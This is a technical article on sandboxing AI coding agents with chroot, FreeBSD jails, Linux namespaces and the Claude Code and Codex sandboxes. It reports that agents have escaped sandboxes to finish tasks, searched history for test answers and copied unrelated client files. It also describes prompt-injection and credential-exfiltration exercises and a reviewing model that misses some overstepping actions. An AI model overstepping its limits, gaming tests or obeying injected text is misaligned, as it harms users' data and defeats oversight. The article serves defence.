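# Sandboxes, chroot jails and outbound firewalls for containing AI coding agents

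## What a coding agent can reach on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work using tools to read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Developers often run these agents on their own computers, which hold private files and are connected to the internet, so a mistake or a manipulated instruction can do damage well outside the project. Engineers limit that damage with sandboxes, which are environments where a program can reach only the files, network hosts and system functions that someone has allowed. Sandboxing techniques include the chroot jail, an old Unix feature that changes which folder a program treats as the top of the file system; virtual machines, which are simulated computers; and proxies, which relay network requests and can refuse them.

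Earlier programming assistants had little need for containment. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI programming tools into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5. At L0, the tool suggests the next line and a person accepts or rejects it. At L3, the tool runs commands and installs packages, and from that level on a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At L4, a person looks at the finished result but no longer approves each step.

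Suppose Ana, a freelance developer, keeps a client's Python project in a folder named `shop`. One of the project's tests fails, so she starts a coding agent in that folder and asks it to fix the test. Her laptop holds much more than `shop`.

| On Ana's laptop | What it gives access to | Does the test need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The folder `shop` | The project with the failing test | Yes |
| Another client's code | Work that Ana has promised to keep private | No |
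| SSH keys | Servers and code repositories that accept Ana's login | No |
| Cloud credentials | Machines and data that Ana can create or delete at a cloud provider | No |
| The internet connection | Any host in the world | Only the public index that supplies the test's packages |

### From Ana's request to the kernel

Ana's sentence goes first to the harness, an ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex. The harness builds a prompt from her sentence, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers and not on the laptop. The model returns either a message for Ana or a request for a tool call. A request to Codex's shell tool contains the command and can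 also include a working folder and a time limit. Nothing on the laptop has changed yet, because the model produces only text.

The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of another tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six typical steps for a request almost identical to Ana's: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

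To run a command, the harness asks the operating system to start a new process, which is a program in execution. Every file that process opens and every connection it makes goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each process carries a user ID and group IDs, which the kernel compares with a file's permissions. The kernel has no record of what Ana typed or what `shop` is for. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and the real user ID stays the same when the process loads a different program. Some specially marked programs switch to another effective ID as they start, but a test runner is not normally one of them. Ana started the harness, the harness started a shell, and the shell started the test runner, so all of them carry Ana's user ID. If Ana can read her private SSH key, so can the test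 runner.

The working folder in a tool call only sets the point from which relative file names start, so a command can still name a file anywhere else on the disk. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools touch anything outside the starting folder, but Anthropic warns in its security documentation that a shell command, once the user has approved it, can write anywhere the user's account can. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs by default with a real user's permissions and "can do everything the user can do". A sandbox restricts this access. Codex applies one to its commands under the default settings, while Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 harnesses in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* and found that about half of the security mechanisms they could confirm were opt-in.

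The harness handles one short line of text, such as the name of the test runner. The test runner then loads the project's own modules and executes whatever code they contain, as Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String*. Checking the command's text cannot limit what that code does, but the operating system can, because a limit it enforces passes from each process to the processes it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation lists git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit Codex's boundaries this way.

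Bouras and colleagues classify this arrangement as a "confused deputy" problem, the computer security term for a program that holds someone's authority and can end up using it on another party's behalf. The harness has Ana's authority, but the model picks the files and commands on which the harness uses it, and strangers wrote much of the text that shapes the model's choice.

### Three sources of harm

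Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks by whether the harm starts with the user, the model or an outsider.

User misuse can be careless as well as malicious. For example, a developer might tell the agent to clear out old build folders, approve a deletion command without reading it, and lose a folder they still wanted, which they then restore from a backup.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Ana's test fails because a settings file is missing. The agent searches the disk, finds a suitable file in the other client's code and copies it into `shop`. The test passes, but one client's material stays in another client's project until Ana notices and removes it. Anthropic reports that Claude models have misbehaved in this way, leaving a sandbox to finish a task and looking through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic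 thinks better models do not necessarily reduce this risk, because they misread situations less often but are also better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid.

External attackers reach the agent through the files, tools and network connections it uses. For example, the documentation for a package that Ana's test needs might include an instruction for AI agents to add a line praising the package to the project's README. If the agent adds it, the damage is minor, but the package's author has influenced the actions of a program that runs with Ana's permissions.

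Jha and colleagues use five classes of adversary, while Anthropic uses three sources of harm. Their outside attackers, hostile service providers and supply-chain attackers all fit under Anthropic's external attackers. Their "compromised agent" class includes both manipulated agents and those that are simply unreliable. Anthropic's coarser scheme seems preferable here, since Ana would want to know whether she is dealing with an accident or an attack.

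The README example is a small case of prompt injection, in which text that reaches a model makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Jha and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the hostile text is in the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where the agent retrieves it while working. Programming offers many openings for indirect injection. Bouras and colleagues trust only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings, and treat everything from the project folder or a command's output as untrusted, including source comments and error messages. The model reads trusted and untrusted text together in one sequence. Filtering out instructions is impractical because legitimate project documentation is full of them, and a package installation guide is almost entirely instructions.

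An attacker who gets this far will often want exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of private data to someone outside. In an internal Anthropic security exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one of them had the agent send cloud credentials from the employee's home folder to an external address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model did badly because they rely on what the user appears to want, and a legitimate user who had pasted in an attacker's text appeared to be asking for this. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

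### Blast radius and least privilege

Anthropic splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It uses "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The company writes that training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows with each new ability and permission. Giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine at Anthropic, though the company would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier.

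On Ana's laptop, the blast radius of an unrestricted agent includes the other client's code, every server that accepts her keys and anything her cloud account has permission to delete. It is the same whether she asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake or rewrite the whole shop.

The classic remedy is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and that the default should be no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents routinely invert least privilege, because they start with the user's files, credentials and network connection and then read text from strangers. For Ana's request, the agent only needs to read and write `shop`, run the test tools and fetch packages from one index.

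Ana can write that list because her task is small. Least privilege is generally difficult because somebody has to know in advance what the job requires, and a coding agent's needs emerge as it works. Wiesen's team at OpenAI rejected AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, for that reason. AppContainer suits applications whose exact needs are known up front, whereas Codex may use any shell, build tool or package manager.

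CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, tries to predict which files and commands a task will need. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes a list. Ordinary code checks the list and freezes it before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have written. Each sub-agent, a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the work, then gets only the permissions its subtask needs. The team tested CapScope and three other arrangements on five Python repair tasks with planted injections, running each arrangement 75 times. The injected action went through in 3 runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 under the others. CapScope completed 68 of its 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 for the others, so the narrower permissions had little effect on repairs in this small test. But CapScope checks tool calls, and its designers say a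 permitted command can still run hostile project code or look at files elsewhere on the disk. They therefore want an operating-system sandbox underneath it.

### Supervising the agent and restricting it

Ana could also give the agent broad access and watch what it does. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to permit an action before the agent takes it. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a second model reviews the actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Both kinds of supervision depend on the user or the model recognising a bad action. People who see many prompts stop reading them, and Anthropic reports that its reviewing model lets through about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

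Restrictions limit what an agent can do, whether the cause is Ana, the model or an attacker. If Ana's cloud credentials are not in the sandbox, no command run there can send them anywhere. Restrictions don't prevent harm inside the sandbox, though, so an agent with access only to `shop` can still wreck it.

The products combine the two approaches, and their settings are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documentation, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask. With the usual settings, commands run freely inside the sandbox, and Ana sees a prompt when one needs to go beyond it. The sandbox still limits commands if she turns the prompts off, but if she turns off the sandbox and keeps the prompts, she has to catch any harmful command herself.

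### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose Ana restricts only the agent's file access. The agent can open `shop` but none of her other files, so it can't read her SSH keys. It can still connect to any host, so a successful prompt injection could make it send the client's unpublished code to a stranger.

If she restricts only the network, the agent can read her keys but has no obvious place to send them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that this protection is fragile too, because an agent that can alter files anywhere can escape the sandbox and regain network access. Other programs on the laptop run outside the sandbox with full internet access, and they read settings files when they start. A command that can change those files can influence what the programs do.

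In practice, some limits are also looser than others. In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code's sandbox as letting commands write only in the working folder by default but read the entire computer, apart from certain denied folders. Codex's default is similar. With settings like these, commands inside the sandbox may well be able to read Ana's keys unless she blocks their folder herself, so it is mainly the network limit that keeps the keys on the laptop.

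Ana cannot cut the connection, because the test needs its packages. Zhu and colleagues tested network isolation on coding tasks with planted attacks. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the agents' success at the legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points. Ana instead needs an allowlist, which permits connections to listed destinations and refuses all others, and the list has to include the package index. The packages bring in text and code written by strangers, and private files and a route to the outside may both be within reach.

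## The chroot jail and the jails that followed it

The oldest tool that could hide the rest of Ana's laptop from the agent is chroot, short for "change root". It is a system call, a request from a program to the kernel. The root directory, written `/`, is the top folder of the file system, and every full file name starts there. Chroot makes a different folder the root directory for a process. People call that folder a chroot jail because the process can no longer name the files outside it.

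### How the kernel looks up a file

Suppose Ana's laptop runs Linux and the test runner asks to open `/home/ana/shop/settings.ini`. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel starts the search for a path that begins with `/` at the root directory of the process that asked. The kernel records this directory for each process, and it is normally the real top of the file system. From there the kernel works down one name at a time, through `home`, `ana` and `shop` to the file. The search for a relative path, such as `tests/test_cart.py`, starts at the process's working directory instead.

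Chroot changes the root directory recorded for a process. If that root is `/srv/jail` and the process asks for `/home/ana/shop/settings.ini`, the kernel starts at `/srv/jail` and opens the file that programs outside the jail reach at `/srv/jail/home/ana/shop/settings.ini`. The name `..` usually means the folder one level up, but in the new root directory it refers to that directory itself, according to an early Unix manual page, Typewritten Software's *chroot(2)*, so a path cannot use `..` to climb out.

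A child process inherits its parent's root directory and keeps that root when it loads a different program, as the Linux manual page *chroot(2)* explains. If the harness starts a shell in the jail, a test runner started from that shell and anything the tests launch will be in the jail too.

Only a process with administrator privileges can make the call. GNU's *chroot* documents a terminal command of the same name. The command changes the root, moves the working folder there and runs the program the user named. That program runs as the user who started the command, usually the administrator, unless an option names another user. Ana should name an ordinary user, for reasons given below.

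### Origin and first uses

Chroot first appeared in 7th Edition Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1979. The manual of the time, preserved as Typewritten Software's *chdir(2)*, describes it in two sentences on a page it shares with chdir, the call that changes the working folder. The code, which FreeBSD developer Warner Losh reprints in *Whither chroot?* (2020), was also short. It checks that the caller is the administrator and then stores a folder as the process's new root.

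Chroot was already in 7th Edition Unix, though for years the usual story was that Bill Joy had added it to Berkeley's version in March 1982. Kamp and Watson, in *Jails*, their 2000 paper on FreeBSD's successor to chroot, took that date from Marshall Kirk McKusick, who had worked on Berkeley's system. Losh compared the source code of successive versions and found that the 1982 change had only moved the function, which was identical in 7th Edition. McKusick agreed, as Losh recorded in *svn commit* (2020) when correcting FreeBSD's manual.

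McKusick's best guess was that Joy wanted chroot so that he could build the forthcoming 4.2BSD system using only the files in its own folder, and nothing from the running system. McKusick remembered no other early use. Later, anonymous FTP servers, which let strangers download files without an account, used chroot to keep them out of the rest of the system. Kamp and Watson point out that nobody had designed chroot as a security mechanism.

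### Building a jail for Ana's test

A jail made from an empty folder is very safe, but nothing can run in it. Python, for example, would be missing, because the kernel would look for it under the new root. GNU's instructions distinguish statically linked programs, which contain their library code, from dynamically linked ones, which load shared libraries when they start. A static program can run in a jail that contains nothing else, but a dynamic one needs its libraries in the expected places, along with any data and device files it uses.

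Ana can copy these things into the jail or mount them, which makes an existing folder appear at a second place in the file system. The engineering blog tspi.at (2026) describes a FreeBSD jail for Codex that mounts the system's program and library folders read-only and adds a writable home folder. A similar arrangement would suit Ana's project:

| What the test needs | How Ana provides it | Can the agent change it? |
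|---|---|---|
| Python, a shell and the test tools | Mount the system's program folders | No |
| A compiler, if a package has parts written in C | Mount it with the other programs | No |
| Shared libraries and the index used to find them | Mount the libraries and build the index if it is missing | No |
| The project's Python packages | Install them in a folder inside the jail | Yes, if the agent has to add packages |
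| User names, host-name settings and security certificates | Copy a few files into a new `/etc` | No |
| Basic devices such as `/dev/null` | Provide a minimal set | Only by using them |
| Temporary storage | Create an empty `/tmp` | Yes |
| The folder `shop` | Mount it, so that repairs reach the real project | Yes |

Until a command had built the library index, programs in tspi.at's jail could fail to find libraries that were present. The jail's read-only protection comes from the mounts, not from chroot. tspi.at tested this protection by trying to create a file in one of the mounted folders, which produced an error.

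Once the jail is running, the agent can no longer see the other client's code, Ana's SSH keys or the file that holds her cloud credentials. A request for `/home/ana/.ssh` fails because no such folder exists under the new root. This would have kept the agent from copying the other client's settings file. But the jail only hides what Ana doesn't mount, so if she mounts her whole home folder to save time, the agent can see everything in it again.

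Many developers keep credentials such as tokens in environment variables rather than files. A process passes these named values to its children, and chroot doesn't change them. The script that starts Codex in tspi.at's jail clears the environment first and sets only the variables the agent needs.

### What chroot leaves open

The jailed test runner can still connect to any host on the internet, so the risk of exfiltration remains. It can also reach services on the laptop. If Ana has a database running for the other client, chroot hides the database's files, but a command in the jail can still connect to it and query it.

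Kamp and Watson note that a process in a chroot can also observe and interfere with processes outside it. A command running under Ana's user ID could, for example, shut down her editor. It could also fill the disk or use up the processor's time, two problems listed on USENIX's lecture slide *Chroot*.

Processes in the jail also use the same kernel as the rest of the laptop, so they can reach a kernel flaw as easily as processes outside it can. An administrator in a chroot is still the administrator of the whole machine. *The Jail Is a Rather Better Container* (Voss, 2026) points out that this account can load new code into the kernel or reconfigure the network. Ana should therefore run the agent as an ordinary user.

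According to the Linux manual page *chroot(2)*, the call "changes an ingredient in the pathname resolution process and does nothing else", and it is "not intended to be used for any kind of security purpose". People have found many ways out of chroot jails. For Ana, a chroot is a reasonable guard against an agent that enters the wrong folder by mistake, but a poor one against hostile code in a package.

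### FreeBSD jails

Kamp and Watson wanted to help companies that hosted several customers' websites on one machine. Each customer wanted an administrator account to install software and manage services, but an ordinary administrator account would have given each customer control over the others. Kamp and Watson's solution was a system call named jail, which FreeBSD 4.0 included in March 2000. It attaches a record to the process that calls it and then calls chroot. The process's children inherit the record, and no process can leave its jail.

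The kernel consults this record in the places that chroot ignores:

- **Files.** The jail uses chroot's view of the file system, with added checks that block the ways out known at the time.
- **Processes.** A jailed process can neither see processes outside its jail nor send them signals.
- **Network.** Each jail has one network address and cannot use any other as its own. If a jailed process tries to contact the laptop's internal address, 127.0.0.1, the kernel substitutes the jail's address. Ana's other database would therefore be out of reach if it listened only on the internal address.
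- **Administrator.** A jailed administrator can read or delete any ordinary file in the jail and stop any process there, but cannot load kernel code, mount file systems or change the network configuration.

To enforce the last of these, Kamp and Watson went through about 260 places where the kernel checked for administrator powers. They let a jailed administrator pass in only about 35. Refusal was the default, so new kernel code would also refuse jailed administrators unless its programmer decided otherwise. The current version works in a similar way. Voss counts 244 separate privileges in FreeBSD 15.1, of which a jail gets 60 by default. (The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that jails have become more permissive.)

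Giving a jail its own address does not limit which hosts it can contact, so the machine's owner has to add firewall rules for that address. *Jails and Containers*, a chapter of the FreeBSD handbook, describes one option that gives a jail all of the host's addresses and another, called VNET, that gives it its own network interfaces and routes. The setup described on the blog tspi.at uses the first option so that Codex can easily reach a language model running locally.

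### Linux namespaces

Linux developers added similar restrictions one at a time. A namespace, as *namespaces(7)* defines it, makes a shared system resource look to a group of processes like their own separate copy. Four kinds matter most for Ana:

- A **mount namespace** gives processes their own arrangement of mounted folders. Ana's agent could have `shop` and the Python tools in its arrangement, with the rest of her home folder left out.
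- A **process namespace**, which Linux calls a PID namespace, gives them their own numbered list of processes, so the agent can't see or stop her editor.
- A **network namespace** gives them their own network devices and ports. A new one has no connection to the outside until somebody adds one.
- A **user namespace** gives them their own user and group IDs. A process can be the administrator inside it while the kernel treats it as Ana everywhere else.

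User namespaces also let ordinary users build a chroot jail without an administrator's password, on systems that allow them to create such namespaces. This works because Linux requires the privilege to call chroot only within the process's own user namespace.

Voss dates Linux mount namespaces to 2002, process and network namespaces to 2008, and fully usable user namespaces to 2013. Each works without the others. Web browsers use some of them to isolate parts of a page, and containers combine them with other kernel features. But a program has to set up each one it needs, and if it creates a mount namespace but no network namespace, the agent has the same open network connection as in a chroot. In *The Sandbox Inside the Jail*, Voss argues that most Linux escapes come from such gaps between these separate mechanisms. Such mistakes do happen, but Voss advocates for FreeBSD and gives no count,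 so it is hard to assess whether they cause most escapes.

Even a correctly assembled sandbox may protect less than its user expects. Stanford's jai, a Linux tool for running coding agents, uses a mount namespace to make the working folder writable and most of the system read-only. In its default mode, according to jai's *Run the agent. Keep your files*, changes to the home folder go to a separate layer and the original files stay intact, but the agent can still read them. It could therefore steal the user's SSH keys, even though it couldn't delete them. A stricter mode gives the agent an empty home folder and a different user ID.

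| | Chroot | FreeBSD jail | Linux namespaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First available | 1979 | 2000 | 2002 to 2013 for the four kinds above |
| Files | New top folder | New top folder, with stronger checks | Separate arrangement of mounts |
| Other processes | Visible | Hidden | Hidden by a process namespace |
| Network | Shared with the host | Own address, or own interfaces with VNET | Own devices with a network namespace |
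| Administrator inside | Full powers over the machine | Most powers removed | Powers limited by a user namespace |
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Shared with the host |

### Coding agents in FreeBSD jails

Some developers now run coding agents in jails of this kind. wal.sh's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents with FreeBSD Jails* describes a setup with two small computers costing under $400 in total. The developer works on one, which holds the important credentials. The agents run on the other, which cannot log in to the first. Each agent has its own jail and its own limited credentials. Claude Code runs in the jails with its approval prompts turned off. An agent can see about five processes and none of the host's home folders. If it damages its jail, the developer can restore an earlier snapshot.

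These are thin jails, which share one read-only copy of the operating system. The shared copy takes about 459 MB, and each jail adds about 380 MB of packages and settings. Five jails would need roughly 2.4 GB, although wal.sh gives the total as 2.8 GB. Creating a jail takes about three seconds, not counting installing the agent's tools. Those tools probably account for most of the 380 MB, since a new thin jail takes about 5 MB, according to Voss.

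Neither wal.sh nor tspi.at relies on a jail to contain a determined attacker. The tspi.at article uses a jail for an agent that is "buggy or overly enthusiastic" and recommends a separate physical machine for anything likely to be malicious. wal.sh cites a 2025 audit that found about 50 kernel flaws a process could use to escape a jail, and treats the separation between the two computers as the main defence. That separation protects the developer's credentials but not the code inside the jail. The setup is supposed to let agents reach only code-hosting sites and package servers, but the published firewall rules allow connections to any host on the standard web and SSH ports, so an agent that followed an attacker's instructions could still upload the project it was working on.

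## How current coding agents restrict files through the operating system

Claude Code and Codex each come with a sandbox, so Ana doesn't have to build a jail by hand. Wiesen writes that Codex has to work with the user's actual project and tools, and Claude Code takes the same approach. Both sandboxes leave the laptop's files where they are and limit what each command can do with them. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes versions for macOS, Linux and Windows, which rely on different operating system features.

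### From a settings file to the kernel

Suppose Ana's laptop runs Linux, she has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and the agent asks to run her failing test. The command goes through four stages:

1. **Policy.** Claude Code combines its built-in defaults with the paths in Ana's settings files. The result is a list of folders that commands can read or write.
2. **Translation.** It turns the list into instructions for bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces. On a Mac, it would produce a set of rules for Seatbelt, which is part of macOS.
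3. **Launch.** Bubblewrap sets up the restrictions and starts a shell inside them. The shell starts the test runner.
4. **Enforcement.** Whenever the test runner opens a file, the kernel applies the restrictions. Claude Code plays no part in this stage.

The kernel checks file requests rather than the command's text, so the boundary holds, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The boundary also covers every process the test runner starts. If Ana edits the path lists during a session, the new lists apply from the next command.

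### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Bubblewrap creates a user namespace and a mount namespace, so it can rearrange the file system for one command without an administrator's password. Codex uses it to stack mounts on top of one another, and a later mount covers an earlier one:

| Order | Folder | Access for the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/`, the whole file system | Read |
| 2 | `/home/ana/shop` | Read and write |
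| 3 | `.git` and `.codex` inside `shop` | Read |

Claude Code uses a similar setup. Every program on the laptop keeps its usual path, so the tests can find Python without any copying. Codex also sets a flag that prevents specially marked programs, such as `sudo`, from switching to a user ID with more privileges.

Bubblewrap depends on ordinary users being allowed to create user namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 restricts by default. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users to load a security profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap. OpenAI prefers this to lifting the restriction for every program on the machine.

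Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that restricts file access without namespaces. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it will need in each. The kernel then blocks all other file operations by that program and its children, and they can't undo the restriction. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (November 2025) described Codex as using Landlock for its file limits on Linux. OpenAI has since moved to bubblewrap and keeps Landlock as a fallback where bubblewrap doesn't work. One reason is probably that a Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything below it, and another rule can't take part of that access away. For example, Landlock can't make `shop` writable and keep `shop/.git` read-only. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command under a policy that the available method can't enforce.

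Seccomp filters system calls. Before the kernel carries out a call, it runs a short program that checks which call it is and its numerical arguments. This filter can't read a file's name, because the call contains only the memory address where the name is stored. Seccomp therefore can't tell `shop` from Ana's SSH folder, but it can block a whole class of requests. Codex uses it to help cut off the network. Claude Code offers it as an option for blocking Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. A service outside the sandbox may accept requests through a socket and act on files that the command itself can't touch. Anthropic warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program for running containers, effectively gives a command access to the host.

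### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt comes with macOS, so Ana wouldn't need to install anything on a Mac. The harness writes a profile, which is a text file of rules about files, network connections and other operations, and starts the command under it. The kernel then checks each operation against the profile.

The macOS kernel checks these rules at each write, so they can cover a file that doesn't exist yet. A Linux mount needs an existing file or directory to attach to. To stop a command from creating a protected file on Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file at that path while the command runs, then removes it. If someone kills the session before the clean-up, the empty file remains, and Claude Code may be unable to save Ana's permission choices until she deletes it.

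The difference between Macs and Linux has a larger effect in the sandbox runtime, Anthropic's release of its sandbox as a separate program. On a Mac, the runtime also protects repositories that the agent creates or downloads during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files only once, at launch, so Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything that an unattended session created.

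### The Codex sandbox on Windows

Windows had no equivalent that suited Codex. Wiesen's team considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop, but the user's project and tools would not have been inside it, and home editions of Windows lack it. They also considered Windows integrity levels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. But to let Codex write in `shop`, they would have had to mark the folder as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust program on the machine write there too.

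The Codex team built its own sandbox from ordinary Windows permissions. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers, or SIDs, and each file or folder has an access control list that sets what each SID can do with it. Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` that doesn't belong to any person. During setup, it gives this SID write access to the workspace but not to the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside it.

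Codex then runs each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges, and this type makes Windows check every write twice. The user account behind the token must have permission, and so must at least one SID on a list containing `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the group Everyone. A write in `shop` passes both checks. A write to Ana's shell start-up file fails the second check unless she has made the file writable for everyone. For reads, Windows checks only the user account's permissions.

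OpenAI's first prototype of the Codex sandbox for Windows ran commands under the user's own account. It couldn't reliably block network access, because it only set environment variables that pointed network tools to a dead address, and programs could ignore them. Windows Firewall can block a particular user's traffic, but it can't select processes by the restricting SIDs (security identifiers) in their access tokens. OpenAI therefore had Codex create two user accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and add firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the first. This setup requires an administrator's approval, which the team had hoped to avoid.

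The extra accounts also made it harder to launch commands. Codex runs as Ana and couldn't reliably start a restricted process as another user, so it now starts a small helper program under the sandbox account. The helper creates a restricted version of its own token and launches the command with it.

By default, one Windows user can't read another's home folder, so the new sandbox accounts could not have read Ana's cloud credentials. But Wiesen's team wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the real user can read, so that Ana's tools would keep working. Codex's set-up program therefore gives these accounts read access to her home folder and to the main system and program folders.

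Codex keeps the earlier design as a fallback for users who can't get an administrator's approval. The fallback has weaker network limits, and Codex rejects some combinations of read and write rules under it. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows. To get one, Windows users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

### Claude Code and Codex compared

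In December 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still described Claude Code's sandbox as off by default. The table compares the sandbox, when turned on, with Codex's usual settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off | On |
| Systems | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | macOS, Linux, WSL2, native Windows |
| Commands can read | Most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials | Almost everything the user can read |
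| Commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, temporary folders and any folders the user adds |
| Read-only inside the project | Claude Code's own settings, editor settings, shell start-up files, git's hooks and settings | `.git`, `.codex` and, on Windows at least, `.agents` |
| Child processes | Same limits | Same limits |
| After a refusal | The model can ask to run the command outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval to go beyond the sandbox |
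| If the sandbox can't do its job | Commands run without it, unless the user has changed a setting | Codex refuses policies it can't enforce |

If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox but bubblewrap is missing, commands run with full access by default. This seems to be the more serious weakness in Claude Code's defaults. The user can prevent it with the `failIfUnavailable` setting, which makes Claude Code exit instead.

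A git commit writes to several files in the `.git` folder. Claude Code protects only git's settings and hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically, so the agent can normally commit from inside the sandbox. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, so a commit should need approval.

When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the command fails, and the model receives the error and may request a retry outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, Ana sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode a second model decides whether to allow the retry. If she has already written a rule that approves the command, it runs outside the sandbox with no prompt. She can turn off these retries with Anthropic's strict sandbox mode.

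In Codex, a reviewing model can answer eligible approval requests in the user's place. Codex also has rules that allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox, forbid them, or require approval first. OpenAI often prefers these rules to loosening the sandbox for every command.

Before version 2.1.324, turning on Claude Code's sandbox also removed most permission prompts for commands run inside it. Users now have to choose that behaviour separately.

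### Three requests from Ana's test

Ana's test runner makes three file requests while the sandbox is on. Claude Code and Codex give the same answers under the settings in the table:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a results file in `/home/ana/shop` | Allowed |
| Write to `/home/ana/.bashrc` | Refused |
| Read `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` | Allowed |

The kernel follows the results file's path into `shop` and reaches the writable mount. The ordinary permission check also passes because Ana owns the folder, so the kernel allows the write.

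The second file, `.bashrc`, holds commands that the shell runs each time Ana opens a terminal. A test might try to change it for an innocent reason, such as adding a tool's folder to the list of places where the shell looks for programs. Ana's user ID would normally permit the change, but the file is on the read-only mount, so the kernel blocks it and the test runner gets the error "Read-only file system". On a Mac, the Seatbelt profile would block the write.

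The third file holds the keys to Ana's cloud account. A read-only mount permits reading and the file belongs to Ana, so the kernel lets the agent read it. The agent can also read it on Windows, where the extra check applies only to writes.

A write limit protects files from damage but doesn't keep them private, because their contents can leak without a forbidden write. If the test fails and prints every setting it has found, including the cloud keys, the harness adds the output to the next prompt, and the keys go to the company that runs the model. A network limit on the agent's commands would not stop this, because the harness sends the prompt from outside the sandbox. The test could also save the output in `shop`, where Ana might later commit it and publish it with the rest of the project.

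File rules don't cover credentials in environment variables, and commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit those variables from the harness. Ana can list the variables that Claude Code should remove before running each command.

### Limiting what commands can read

Sandboxes allow broad read access by default because many tools need it. Command-line tools read their own credential files to log in, according to the documentation for Koda, a small open-source coding agent. Koda therefore follows Codex in protecting those files from changes but leaving them readable. Programs may also be installed in the home folder. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by the software company makandra, describes a setup that blocks reads of the home folder except for the current project and folders such as `.rbenv` and `.nvm`, where developers keep versions of Ruby and Node.js.

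Ana could block only the files she knows to be sensitive. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so she would have to name her SSH folder, her cloud credentials and anything else herself. Codex added a similar option in version 0.125, described in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, April 2026). Blocking only named files breaks few tools, but it leaves a token exposed if a new program stores it somewhere she hasn't thought of.

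A Codex rule can use a pattern to block every file whose name ends in `.env`, where projects often store passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for the matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many folders deep it looks. With a limit of three, a matching file deeper than that would presumably stay readable.

The safer method is to block everything and then reopen what the task needs. OpenAI publishes a Codex profile that blocks reading across the whole disk, reopens a small set of system folders that common tools need, and makes the workspace writable apart from the protected folders. When rules overlap, the more specific path takes precedence, and if two rules name the same path, the denial applies. Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting hides the home folder and other places with user files. It leaves git's general settings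 readable so that commits still carry the user's name, but keeps git's stored passwords blocked.

Ana should use one of these stricter policies for the `shop` test. She needs the project, Python and the test tools, and she can restore access to a folder if something fails. The choice is harder for a developer who uses the agent to manage cloud machines, because cloud management tools need credentials that the policy would hide.

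### Why project settings must be read-only

The agent needs write access to `shop`, but some files there control programs that run outside the sandbox. Suppose the project has a git hook that runs a slow check before every commit, and the agent edits the hook script to skip the check. The next time Ana commits from her own terminal, git runs the edited script outside the sandbox, with her full permissions.

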